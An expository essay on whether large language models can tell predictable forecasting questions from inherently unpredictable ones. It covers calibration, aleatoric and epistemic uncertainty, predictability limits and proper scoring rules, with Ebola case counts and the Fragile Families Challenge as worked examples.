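# Do AI systems know which questions are inherently unpredictable?

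## Forecasts as distributions, and what it would be to know that a question is unpredictable

Forecasters can predict some quantities closely and others hardly at all, and skill does little to change which are which. Astronomers can time an eclipse to the second decades ahead, but nobody can predict a small company's share price next year with similar precision. A good forecaster therefore gives a narrow range for the eclipse and a wide one for the share price. People now put forecasting questions to large language models, the AI systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Anyone who acts on the answers has reason to care whether these models can distinguish predictable questions from unpredictable ones. Most of the direct evidence on this dates from 2025 and 2026.

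Suppose a model is asked how many people will live in greater Montréal in 2027, and how many confirmed Ebola cases the Democratic Republic of the Congo will have recorded by mid-May 2027, six months after the count of 17 November 2026. A good answer to either question gives three numbers, called the p10, p50 and p90. The forecaster thinks the outcome has a 10% chance of falling below the p10, an equal chance of falling above or below the p50, and a 10% chance of exceeding the p90.

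*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) reproduces the answer that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave to the Montréal question. The model answered about 4.76 million, with a plausible range of 4.52 to 4.96 million, though the question did not call for one. It gave no probability for the range, but one can treat the ends as a p10 and a p90. A city of that size gains or loses at most a few percent of its people in a year, so a range whose top is only about a tenth above its bottom is reasonable.

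The Ebola question needs a different kind of answer. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) puts the cumulative count on 17 November at 11,613, which cannot fall unless it is corrected. New cases were arriving at 400 to 500 a week, according to Xinhua's *WHO warns Ebola outbreak in DR Congo remains concerning amid rising infections* (2026). At 450 a week, the total would reach about 23,000 by mid-May. But the rate was changing. DR Congo reported 1,472 cases in the three weeks to 7 November, up 6% from 1,388 in the previous three weeks. Cases were falling in Ituri province but had risen 31% in North Kivu. If national cases kept growing by 6% every three weeks, the total would reach about 29,000 by mid-May. If they grew at North Kivu's pace, it would be close to 70,000, and if they fell by a quarter every three weeks, it would stay under 16,000. A forecaster might use these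 calculations to arrive at the figures in the table, which are illustrative and not an official forecast.

| Quantity | p10 | p50 | p90 | p90 divided by p10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population of greater Montréal, 2027 | 4.52 million | 4.76 million | 4.96 million | 1.1 |
| Confirmed Ebola cases in DR Congo by mid-May 2027 | 16,000 | 24,000 | 50,000 | 3.1 |
| New cases only, from 17 November | 4,400 | 12,400 | 38,400 | 8.7 |

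The Ebola range also extends much further above the p50 than below it. Another forecaster might lower the p90, since the largest Ebola epidemic so far, in West Africa in 2014–2016, led to a little over 28,000 reported cases. AP's *Ebola outbreak in Central Africa could reach 20,000 cases* (2026) made that comparison in June. That forecaster would still need a wide range, because the count in this outbreak grew about thirtyfold in under six months, from the 378 confirmed cases that *Assessment of Risk to the U.S. Population from the Ebola Disease Outbreak* (2026) gives for DR Congo and Uganda together on 2 June.

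That same week the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) modeled the outbreak using three assumed death counts and four levels of isolation. CDC's *Update on Ebola Outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2026) projected more than 20,000 cases within three months for two of the three death counts if only 20% of patients were isolated within two days of their first symptoms. Three months later, Shroff's *Bundibugyo Ebola outbreak surpasses 5,700 cases without a validated vaccine* (2026) reported 5,794 confirmed cases. The gap does not prove the model wrong, because each scenario depended on its assumptions and confirmed cases exclude untested infections. It does suggest how widely careful answers to such a question can differ. Some of that spread is epistemic uncertainty, which more knowledge would remove, and some is aleatoric uncertainty, which it would not.

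### The vocabulary of ranges

A full forecast assigns a probability to every possible value of the quantity. Statisticians call this a predictive distribution, and *Probabilistic Forecasting* (Gneiting and Katzfuss, 2014) defines a probabilistic forecast as one that takes this form. The p10, p50 and p90 are three of the distribution's quantiles, the values below which the outcome should fall 10%, 50% and 90% of the time. Two quantiles bound a prediction interval. The interval from p10 to p90 should contain the outcome 80% of the time, and a 90% interval runs from p5 to p95.

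Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated intervals. If a forecaster gives 80% intervals for fifty questions and 37 outcomes land inside, her coverage is 74%. With so few questions, that shortfall could easily be bad luck. Qin and Andriushchenko asked eleven models for 90% intervals on 1,000 questions about events reported between September 2025 and January 2026. The best coverage was 79.1%, from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. With 1,000 questions, chance can explain a gap of one or two points, but not one of about 11.

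Calibration is a broader notion than coverage. *Verifying probabilistic forecasts*, by Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, calls a forecasting method calibrated if events "declared to have probability p occur with relative frequency p". Over 200 forecasts, about 20 outcomes should fall below the p10 and about 20 above the p90. If 50 fall above the p90 and none below the p10, coverage is still 75%, close to the expected 80%, but the forecasts are too low.

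Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, not on the outcomes. Someone whose 80% intervals for city populations average 0.3 million in width is sharper than someone whose intervals average 0.5 million. Because anyone can make a forecast sharp by writing down a narrow range, *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) sets the goal, since adopted by most of the field, of being as sharp as possible while staying calibrated.

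Their paper also warns that a forecaster can pass a calibration check while giving wider intervals than an ideal forecaster would. They simulated 10,000 days of weather. On each day the state of the atmosphere sets a centre, drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1, and the outcome is that centre plus noise, also of variance 1. An ideal meteorologist sees the centre and gives an 80% interval 2.6 units wide. A "climatological" forecaster uses only the long-run record and issues the same distribution every day, with an 80% interval 3.6 units wide. Both pass the usual check, which tests whether outcomes land evenly across the percentiles of the forecasts.

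A small change to this example makes it about unpredictability. Suppose half the questions are calm, with outcomes scattered around zero by a standard deviation of 1, and half are wild, with a standard deviation of 10. A forecaster who can tell them apart gives 80% intervals of plus or minus 1.3 for the calm questions and plus or minus 12.8 for the wild ones. A forecaster who cannot gives plus or minus 8.4 every time. That fixed interval contains nearly every calm outcome and 60% of the wild ones, which averages to 80%, so the forecaster has perfect overall coverage without knowing which questions are hard.

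She lacks width adaptation, which means widening ranges on less predictable questions and narrowing them on more predictable ones. Computing coverage separately for the calm and the wild questions would reveal this. Gneiting and colleagues describe a strict version of this requirement, "complete" calibration, in which a forecaster must be calibrated on every subsequence of the forecasts as well as on the whole. Proper scoring rules, under which honest reporting earns the best score on average, can also reveal the problem.

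### Three ways to get a distribution from a language model

A language model writes in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single digits. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software picks one.

The simplest way to get a distribution from a model is to ask for it in words. Qin and Andriushchenko's prompt requests a lower bound, a median and an upper bound at a given probability level. In *OPENESTIMATE*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) had models choose a type of distribution and fill in its parameters. The models picked normal distributions, beta distributions, which suit proportions, and log-normal distributions, which have a long upper tail. *OPENESTIMATE* concerns unfamiliar statistics from existing datasets, not future events, but the same format can be used for forecasts. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*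 (2022) had already pointed out that probabilities in words can express continuous distributions and that the method works with any model that writes text.

Researchers can also ask a model the same question many times and collect the answers. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) gave Meta's Llama-2-7B several series of numbers, drew 100 continuations of each, and used the quantiles of those continuations as the model's distribution. This is slow and takes a lot of computation. The spread also depends on the "temperature", a setting unrelated to the question that flattens or sharpens the token probabilities before each draw.

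The remaining way is to read the token probabilities directly. For a multiple-choice question, the probabilities of the option letters are enough. A model writes a number piece by piece, so the probabilities of the pieces have to be multiplied. If the probability of "1" as the first digit is 0.5, of "2" following it is 0.3, and of the number ending there is 0.9, then the answer 12 has probability 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.9, or 0.135. Repeated sampling at a temperature of 1 approaches the same distribution if the model writes its number straight away. If the model reasons in writing first, its reasoning differs each time, and the token probabilities after one piece of reasoning describe the distribution for that reasoning only.

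A model's stated distribution need not agree with its token probabilities. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) therefore treats a probability printed as text as a separate channel. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, measured the disagreement on the World Values Survey, which records how real people answered. On average across three models, the two channels had different most likely answers on 37% of the questions. The token probabilities were concentrated on one or two options. The stated percentages were slightly flatter than the distribution of people's answers, but much closer to it in shape than the token probabilities were.

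*BehaviorBench* (2026) found a similar advantage for stated distributions over sampled ones in most general-purpose models. Models built for behavioural science tended to do better when sampled, and one of them, Centaur-70B, ranked second when sampled and last when asked to state the distribution. All of these results concern how opinions vary across people, and they may not carry over to the spread of possible futures.

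A model may state a different distribution each time it is asked the same question. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked Llama-3.3-70B twenty times how likely a traveller from Indianapolis was to choose each of 300 airports. The first reply gave some probability to 19 airports, and the twenty replies together gave some to 32. The most likely airports settled quickly, and most of the variation was among the unlikely ones. If numerical forecasts behave the same way, one reply is a better guide to the p50 than to the p10 and p90, which determine the forecast's width.

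A model's stage of training also matters. Developers train a base model only to predict text, then turn it into an assistant through post-training, which uses example conversations, human ratings and graded tasks. In the research that *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) reviews, post-training is associated with a collapse towards the single most typical answer, and right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing over admitting doubt. But post-training can also teach a model to express doubt in words. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) notes that researchers trained GPT-3 in 2022 to state well-calibrated confidence levels, and raises the question of whether this ability would ever arise from predicting text alone.

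### What "know" can mean

A claim that a model knows which questions are unpredictable could mean any of four things.

The claim that a model knows which questions are unpredictable could be about its ranges, which would be wide for the epidemic and narrow for the city. To test this, researchers collect intervals on many questions and compare their widths with the errors, or with the known spread of the outcomes. Qin and Andriushchenko found that all eleven models gave wider intervals, relative to the size of the quantity, where their estimates were further off. Renda and colleagues found only a weak link between confidence and accuracy. A model could produce either result without understanding why a question is hard, since even a purely statistical forecasting program that can't use language can adapt its widths very well.

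The knowledge could also be in the model's activations, the numbers that the network computes internally as it reads the question. Researchers can test for this with a probe, a small model trained to read one piece of information from those activations. Piskorz and colleagues trained probes on Llama-2-7B that estimated, before the model had written any digits, how widely its sampled answers would vary. That variation may not match how unpredictable the real outcome is, and a probe can estimate it well even when the model's answers vary far too little.

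A third claim is that the model can state that nobody can forecast the case count closely, and explain that this is because growth compounds and armed conflict may interrupt the response. Researchers can test this by asking the model for its judgement and reasons, then checking both against cases where they know the answer. A model's stated confidence can differ from its internal signals. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes small models that state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, right or wrong, while their activations still carry usable information about correctness. A model's explanation can also conflict with its forecast range. It might explain well why epidemics surprise people, then give a range as narrow as 23,000 to 25,000 for the May total.

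The most important practical question is whether a model uses its knowledge of unpredictability when it answers or advises. Suppose a health ministry asks how many treatment beds to order for May. A model that gives a wide range when asked for quantiles may still reply with one figure, based on its median forecast. To check for this, testers have to set a task in which uncertainty should change the decision, without using the word "uncertainty" in the prompt. The nearest evidence comes from tests in which models may decline to answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that confidence computed from token probabilities and confidence stated in words each helped predict when a model would abstain. But those questions had right answers, and being unsure of a fact differs from facing a quantity that nobody can forecast.

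Any one of these can be present without the others. Even if a model adapts its ranges to the question, a probe may find nothing in the activations as the model reads it, because the model may work out the width later, in written reasoning or by running a calculation on past data. A model can also be right to decline to give a figure but unable to explain why. The wording of a request also changes how much of the knowledge reaches the user. In their standard prompt, Qin and Andriushchenko asked for a 90% interval. When they asked for an interval without specifying 90%, the coverage of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 fell from 75% to 68%. Most people who ask a chatbot for a forecast never mention a probability level.

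## Inherently unpredictable or merely unknown

To check whether a model knows which questions are inherently unpredictable, a tester first needs a way to identify them. Statisticians usually start from the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, attribute aleatoric uncertainty to inherently random effects and epistemic uncertainty to ignorance. They illustrate the difference by asking whether a coin will land heads or tails, and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili might put 50% on each answer to both questions. She can look up the word in a dictionary, but she can't look up the result of a future coin toss.

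The distinction matters in practice because a forecaster should look for missing knowledge, but should stop looking and give an honest range when the outcome is pure chance. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) applies the same idea to language models, noting that no extra context or training data would let a model improve on 50% for a fair coin.

Many real questions involve both missing knowledge and chance. Fox and Ülkümen (2011) use the example of the US raid on Osama bin Laden's compound. Whether he was there was mainly a matter of missing knowledge, since he either was or was not, but whether the raid would succeed depended more on chance. People can also have incomplete knowledge of the randomness itself. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, point out that the wind on a building varies at random, but that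 engineers have to use past records to estimate how much it varies.

### Five hard cases

Even a coin toss may not be inherently unpredictable. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025) note in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* that someone who knew the coin's full physical state could call the toss with better than even odds, which would make uncertainty about the toss epistemic.

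Now suppose the coin has landed and someone has covered it with a hand. The result is no longer random, and one look would reveal it. But a person who isn't allowed to look should still say 50%, as she would have before the toss, because her forecast depends on what she can find out before she answers, not on whether the event has already happened.

The definition of pi determines every digit, so finding the millionth involves no chance and requires no observation. A laptop can compute it in seconds. But a quiz contestant who has no computer and hasn't memorized the answer can do no better than give each possible digit a 10% chance. She lacks only the computing power to work it out, so a definition of unpredictability has to mention computation as well as information.

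Next year's best-selling song is harder to classify. Some of the uncertainty comes from not knowing facts that record companies know, such as which singers have finished albums. But listeners also copy one another, so a small early lead can grow. According to *Ex ante prediction of cascade sizes on networks of agents* (2011), such social influence makes outcomes harder to predict in advance but can make them easier to predict soon after the process starts. A forecaster in December might have to spread her probability over hundreds of songs, many of them unreleased, but by the next summer she could put most of it on a handful.

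A share price responds to the forecasts themselves. Suppose a share costs $100 and a forecaster whom everyone trusts announces that it will cost $110 next week. Traders will buy at once and the price will rise to nearly $110 today, which leaves next week's change as hard to predict as before. Competition among forecasters removes most of the price movements that anyone could predict from public information. Investors can still estimate how large the movements tend to be. They can know that a small biotechnology company's share price will probably move more than a water utility's without knowing which way either will go.

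### Would complete knowledge settle every question?

The coin suggests a general argument that no question is inherently unpredictable:

1. The complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens later.
2. That state is a fact, so somebody could in principle know it.
3. Anyone who knew the state and the laws, and had unlimited computing, could work out the answer to any question about the future.
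4. If knowledge and computing would settle a question, uncertainty about it is only ignorance.

All uncertainty would then be epistemic. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined a being with this complete knowledge in 1814. Hüllermeier and Waegeman call the coin irreducibly random but make an exception, in parentheses, for such a being.

One reply is that, on the standard reading of quantum mechanics, the past does not determine the future. Two identical radioactive atoms may decay at different times, and nothing about them beforehand explains why. Some physicists prefer deterministic readings, but these do not let an observer predict the decay either. How much this matters for ordinary forecasts depends on whether something magnifies the chance event. Astronomers can ignore quantum chance when timing an eclipse, but it might eventually affect the weather, because the atmosphere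 is chaotic and tiny differences in it grow quickly.

Another reply is that nobody could learn the complete state even if it determined the future. Instruments have limited precision, and measuring a thing can disturb it. To predict an earthquake from the exact condition of the rock, seismologists would need to know the stress at every point along a fault many kilometres deep, and drilling enough holes to measure it would change the stress.

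The claim about unlimited computing can also fail when the forecaster is part of the world. If someone always does the opposite of what he hears forecast, no yes-or-no forecast he hears about his actions can be right, however powerful the computer. The computer might still predict him perfectly if its owner kept the forecast secret, so the limit applies to announced forecasts.

A forecast can be accurate even when people react to it. Suppose 1,000 people would visit a beach if they expected it to be empty, but one of them stays away for every two visitors forecast. A forecast of 1,000 would bring only 500 people, but a forecast of 667 would keep about 333 away and so come true. A forecast can also cause what it predicts. If a trusted analyst announces that a bank will fail, its customers may withdraw their money and bring it down, whereas an announcement that it is safe might have kept it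 open. Either forecast could come true, so the analyst partly chooses the outcome. *FuturICT* (2011), a plan for a large research programme on social systems, distinguishes forecasts that defeat themselves, fulfil themselves or have no effect, and expresses the hope that enough data about a situation would show which to expect.

Engineers need a distinction they can use without settling whether anything is inherently unpredictable. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller thinks more data or a better model could reduce it, and aleatory (or aleatoric) if the modeller foresees no way to reduce it. The label can therefore change when the modeller finds a way to reduce the uncertainty. In a simple example from Hüllermeier and Waegeman, two groups overlap when a model sees only one feature of each item, so some items look impossible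 to classify. Adding a second feature separates the groups completely.

In a review of methods for assessing earthquake hazard, the US National Academies objected to a distinction that shifts in this way, because equally valid choices of model could lead to different decisions. They also questioned whether analysts needed to separate the two kinds of uncertainty at all.

The practical view does not refute the argument for complete knowledge, but it makes the conclusion matter less. Even if Laplace's imaginary being would find nothing unpredictable, a health ministry forecasting Ebola cases still needs to know how closely it could predict them with the records and computers it can get.

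### Trouble with language models

Recent critics have found that the distinction works even less well for language models. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, show that researchers' definitions contradict each other in very simple cases. Suppose a learner has concluded that a coin always lands on the same side, but has no idea which. Its epistemic uncertainty is as high as it can be if measured by how strongly the remaining hypotheses disagree, but close to zero if measured by how many remain. The two kinds of uncertainty have also proved hard to measure separately. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments on image classifiers in which estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty had rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999, so both estimates ranked the images in much the same order.

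Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that more data does not always remove ignorance. The proof uses a situation much like this one: a coin lies covered in one room, and a researcher in another room may watch as many tosses of a different coin as she likes. How the covered coin landed is already settled, but she could watch a million tosses without learning it, when one look under the cover would tell her. If one observation in 10,000 came from the right room, she would need about 10,000 observations to have a good chance of learning the answer. Young concludes that there are three kinds of uncertainty: chance, ignorance that more of the same data would remove, and ignorance that only data from elsewhere would remove. Much of a language model's ignorance about current events is of the third kind. More text about past epidemics won't tell it how many Ebola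 patients clinics admitted yesterday, but a web search might.

A chatbot can also ask the user what a question means. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Who won the championship in 2024?" Language model researchers often classify uncertainty about which championship the user means as aleatoric, because knowing more about sport would not remove it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues object that these researchers then propose to remove the supposedly irreducible uncertainty by asking the user. They would instead call uncertainty epistemic whenever an available experiment could reduce it, and they count a clarifying question as an experiment.

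A model's ignorance also distorts measurements of ambiguity. A common method has a model write several clarified versions of a question and answer each one. If the answers differ, the question is judged ambiguous. But a model that knows of only one championship may name the same winner every time, which makes an ambiguous question look clear. Nahum and colleagues compared the clarified questions without having the model answer them. This detected ambiguous questions slightly better, scoring 63.3 against 60.9 on a scale where guessing scores 50 and perfect detection scores 100.

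Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, call the twofold division "too crude" for language models. They trace uncertainty to the prompt, the model's parameters, its token probabilities and the way the software picks tokens. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025) also calls the usual two categories insufficient and proposes four dimensions. These schemes may help developers find out why a model's answers vary, but they reveal little about how much the world varies. The Ebola question, for example, is hardly ambiguous, since it specifies a country, a date and a way of counting, yet nobody can give a close estimate.

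### The predictability floor

It is more useful to ask how well anyone could forecast a quantity. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) starts from a decision and a loss, which is a penalty for getting it wrong. It measures uncertainty as the lowest loss a forecaster can expect, given her beliefs. If the loss is the squared error of a single guess, this uncertainty equals the variance of her forecast distribution. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability she gave to the actual outcome, it equals the distribution's entropy.

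Because their measure uses the forecaster's own beliefs, it is zero for someone who is completely certain and completely wrong. To describe the question instead of the forecaster, one can average over the outcomes that actually occur and take the best method that anyone could use. The predictability floor of a class of questions is then the lowest expected loss that any method could reach with a stated body of information and a stated budget of time, money and computing. In symbols,

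F(I, B) = min E[L(m(I), Y)],

where I is the information, Y the outcome and L the loss, and the minimum runs over all methods m that cost no more than B. The definition covers a class of questions because anyone can be lucky once. A person who answers 7 for every distant digit of pi will sometimes be right, but over many digits picked at random she will be right about one time in ten.

The table gives floors for the simpler cases, measured by logarithmic loss in bits, where 0 is perfect. The success rate for the filmed toss is invented.

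| Question | Information and budget | Best forecast | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | The coin is fair | 50% for each side | 1 bit |
| Coin toss | A film of the throw, from which a computer calls 75% of tosses correctly | 75% for the side it calls | 0.81 bits |
| Covered coin | No look allowed | 50% for each side | 1 bit |
| Covered coin | One look | Certainty | 0 bits |
| Randomly chosen distant digit of pi | No computer | 10% for each digit | 3.32 bits |
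| Randomly chosen distant digit of pi | A laptop | Certainty | 0 bits |

More information or computing can never raise the floor on a forecast's loss, because a method can ignore it. For forecasters, a question is inherently unpredictable if the floor stays high even with all the information and computing that anyone could obtain before the answer is due. Any loss above that floor is avoidable. But a model without recent case counts should still give a wider range than a ministry that has them, because its range has to reflect the information it lacks as well as the floor.

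The lowest expected error on the same question can differ between two people because one knows more than the other. In a weather simulation by Gneiting and colleagues, the lowest expected squared error is 1 for the ideal meteorologist and 2 for the climatological forecaster, who has less information.

### Estimating the floor

The floor is easiest to find when a tester creates the randomness. If a computer draws numbers from a known distribution, the tester can calculate the best expected score exactly and see how far a model falls short of it. With squared error, the calm and wild questions described earlier have floors of 1 and 100, the squares of their standard deviations. However, a model that handles simple random processes such as dice rolls well may still misjudge real events such as an epidemic.

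When a process is too complicated to calculate, researchers can simulate it many times from the same starting point. No forecaster who knows only the starting point could predict the variation among the runs. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, did this for information cascades, in which people pass something on to one another. Cascades that began with the same user sharing an equally infectious product still reached different final sizes. Suppose the variance in size across all cascades is 100, and the variance among runs with the same start averages 60. Then a forecaster who knows only the start can explain at most 40% of the variance. These limits apply to the simulated world, which may be more or less predictable than the real one. Martin and colleagues left open how the limit would change in a more complex model.

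Where nobody has a trustworthy simulation, organisers can give many teams the same data and see how well the best team predicts. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes one such attempt, the Fragile Families Challenge, which used data from a study of children born in large US cities around 2000. Interviewers had questioned parents, teachers and the children themselves, and visited homes to test and measure the children. The organisers released 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, covering birth to age 9. For half the families, they also released six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades, the child's "grit", the household's material hardship, whether the household had been evicted, whether the main carer had lost a job, and whether the main carer had joined job training. The teams had to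 predict the same outcomes for the other half, using any method they liked.

The organisers received valid entries from 160 teams and scored them by R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average of the released outcomes. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 means that the typical error is only 11% smaller than from guessing the average, and an R² of 0.05 means less than 3% smaller. A simple statistical model with four variables did only slightly worse than the best entries and beat many of the others. It used the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, plus an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it.

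The teams used different methods but made similar predictions. For every outcome, even the two most different entries were closer to each other than the best entry was to the truth. The size of an error depended strongly on the family and only weakly on the method. All the teams tended to miss the same unusual cases, such as children with very high or very low grades and the few families who had faced eviction.

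According to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, R² is hard to compare across yes-or-no events that differ in frequency. In the released data, 6% of families had experienced an eviction, 21% a layoff and 23% job training. Equal R² scores on these outcomes therefore don't necessarily mean they are equally unpredictable.

### Why the predictions failed

The Challenge could not show whether the teams' predictions were as accurate as possible. Sara McLanahan, one of the organisers, told Princeton's school of public affairs that the results might mean that chance shapes lives a great deal, or that social scientists' theories leave out things that matter (Princeton SPIA, 2020). She thought it was too early to know which.

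Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, went back to 40 of the families to learn more about the children's grades. They divide the squared error into two parts. Irreducible error is the variation in grades among children who look identical in the data, which corresponds to the floor for those data with an unlimited budget. Learning error arises because an algorithm only estimates the average grade of such children, and may estimate it badly. The best algorithm's R² for grades was 0.19, so the two parts together made up 81% of the variance, but we can't tell from that score how much came from each.

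The researchers held 114 interviews with 73 people. They deliberately chose many children whose grades were far above or below the best algorithm's prediction, and some whose grades it had predicted well. The main interviewer did not know the child's grades or the prediction.

Some of the surprises came from events after age 9, when the data ended. One girl's father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and the girl began to struggle at school. A boy called Charles had a predicted average of 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 4 but reported 1.75. He attended an online school, and in the term used for that average he had moved to the basement, where he often played video games.

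Other surprises came from facts that the survey had missed or recorded too roughly. Lola had an elderly neighbour who got her ready for school each morning, and grandparents who helped her enrol in a better school. Her average was 3.75, against a prediction of 3.04. Hennessey chose the survey's lowest answer, "not very close", to describe her relationship with her mother. That answer did not show that the two fought physically or that her mother sometimes threw her out of the house. Hennessey's average was 1.25, against a prediction of 2.71.

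These stories make a high floor plausible but do not measure it. People can find causes in hindsight when they explain their lives, and a sample of 40 families, chosen partly for their surprising grades, cannot show how common each cause is. Lundberg and colleagues did not find a small set of missing questions that they thought would have greatly improved the predictions.

Records on more families would reduce the learning error but would not lower the floor. Asking each family more questions would lower it, but an algorithm would then have more to learn. Lundberg and colleagues calculate that even if an expert cut the variables to 1,000, a model that let every pair interact would have 500,500 quantities to estimate. The teams had the grades of only 2,121 children to learn from.

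The best score in a contest therefore shows only that the floor is no higher than that score. The teams in the Challenge also shared one dataset and many of the same methods, so their 160 failures are weaker evidence than 160 independent failures would be. Young's results show that separately trained neural networks can agree completely even when they all miss something that one observation from elsewhere would reveal. Contests have misled people about floors before. For more than two decades, teams competing to predict the shapes of proteins from their sequences were far from accurate on the difficult ones, until the AI system AlphaFold predicted most of them accurately in 2020.

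A floor can also fall because time passes. Nobody could have foreseen Charles's bad term using data that stopped at age 9. Someone who knew midway through the term that he was attending school beside his video games could have made a much better guess.

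## How proper scoring rules test this knowledge

Testers seldom know the floor for a real question. They usually have only the forecasts and the eventual outcomes from which to judge whether the forecaster knew which questions were unpredictable. Overall coverage can't settle this, but proper scoring rules can help if the tester chooses the rule and the questions carefully.

### Why honest forecasts score best

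A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. Some statisticians treat the number as a reward, but most recent work treats it as a penalty, so lower is better.

The simplest example is the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. In *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) credit Glenn Brier as the first, in 1950, to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit.

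Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 70% chance of rain. If she says 70%, her expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. If she says 100%, it is 0.30, and if she says 50%, it is 0.25. In general, a forecaster who believes p and says r expects a penalty of p(1 − p) + (r − p)². The first term depends only on how unsure she is. The second is the added penalty for misreporting, which is zero only when r equals p.

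If the penalty were the plain difference instead of its square, she would do best to exaggerate, because her average penalty would be 0.42 for saying 70% but only 0.30 for saying 100%.

The same idea extends to forecasts of quantities. A scoring rule S is proper if, for every distribution G that a forecaster might believe and every distribution F that she might report,

E[S(G, Y)] ≤ E[S(F, Y)] when the outcome Y follows G.

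A scoring rule is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when F equals G. Squared error, applied to the mean of each forecast, is proper but not strictly proper, because it depends only on that mean.

A language model may have no incentive to improve its score, but the tester still needs a proper scoring rule, because it gives the correct distributions the lowest expected average score over many questions. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, show how improper rules can mislead. They took 16,015 forecasts of air pressure over the Pacific Northwest, each made from five runs of a weather model. The runs agreed too closely, with a typical spread of 2.13 millibars, while the typical error of their average was 3.30. To correct this, the spread could be multiplied by some factor before being turned into a normal distribution. Four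 proper scores were best at factors between 1.62 and 2.41. Two improper scores, based on how much probability the forecast put at or near the outcome, were best at 0.05 and 0.02. Using either of those factors would have shrunk already overconfident forecasts almost to a single number.

Proper scores also reward information. Waghmare and Ziegel present a theorem that forecasters who learn something before each question get the best expected score by reporting the distribution of outcomes given what they have learned. This holds even if the information indicates only how widely outcomes will scatter, not their likely value. A strictly proper score therefore favours forecasters who adjust the width of their distributions from question to question to match the expected scatter.

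### From one quantile to a whole distribution

The proper score for a single quantile is the pinball loss. If the forecaster gives q as the quantile at level τ (0.9 for the p90) and the outcome is y, the loss is

τ × (y − q) if y is at or above q, and (1 − τ) × (q − y) if y is below q.

With the illustrative p90 of 50,000 for Ebola cases, the loss is 0.9 × 20,000, or 18,000, if the count reaches 70,000, and 0.1 × 20,000, or 2,000, if it stops at 30,000. Because of these unequal weights, forecasters minimize their expected loss by reporting the p90 they actually believe. Raising the p90 by one case adds 0.1 to the loss if the outcome falls below it and subtracts 0.9 if the outcome lies above. The expected increase and decrease balance when the chance of a higher outcome is exactly 10%, which is the definition of a p90.

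For a prediction interval from l to u with a stated probability of 1 − α, the interval score is

(u − l) + (2/α) × (the distance by which the outcome misses the interval).

Gneiting and Raftery trace the interval score back to work by Dunsmore in 1968 and Winkler in 1972. An 80% interval has an α of 0.2, so each unit of distance outside it adds a penalty of 10. For a 90% interval, the penalty is 20 per unit. The Ebola range of 16,000 to 50,000 scores 34,000, its width, if the outcome falls inside. If the outcome is 55,000, it scores 34,000 plus 10 × 5,000, or 84,000. A bolder forecast of 20,000 to 30,000 scores only 10,000 if the count ends at 24,000, but 260,000 if it ends at 55,000.

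The interval score does not depend on where within the interval the outcome falls, as *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) points out, so a good median does not improve the score. The score equals the sum of the pinball losses of the interval's two ends, multiplied by 2/α. *When Stress Tests Miss the Risk* (2026) uses the sum without the multiplier, so scores from different papers may need converting before comparison.

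Averaging the pinball loss over every quantile and doubling the result gives the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. The usual formula reaches the same number by another route:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ [F(x) − 1{y ≤ x}]² dx.

Here F(x) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be x or less, and 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if it was and 0 if it was not. The formula adds up the Brier scores for every question of the form "Will the outcome be x or less?" For forecasts with a finite mean, one can also write the CRPS as

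E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. The first term is the average distance between the draws and the outcome. The second gives back half the average distance between two draws. This version is convenient for language models, because a tester can apply it directly to repeated answers. A forecast that consists of a single number has no spread, so its CRPS is just the absolute error.

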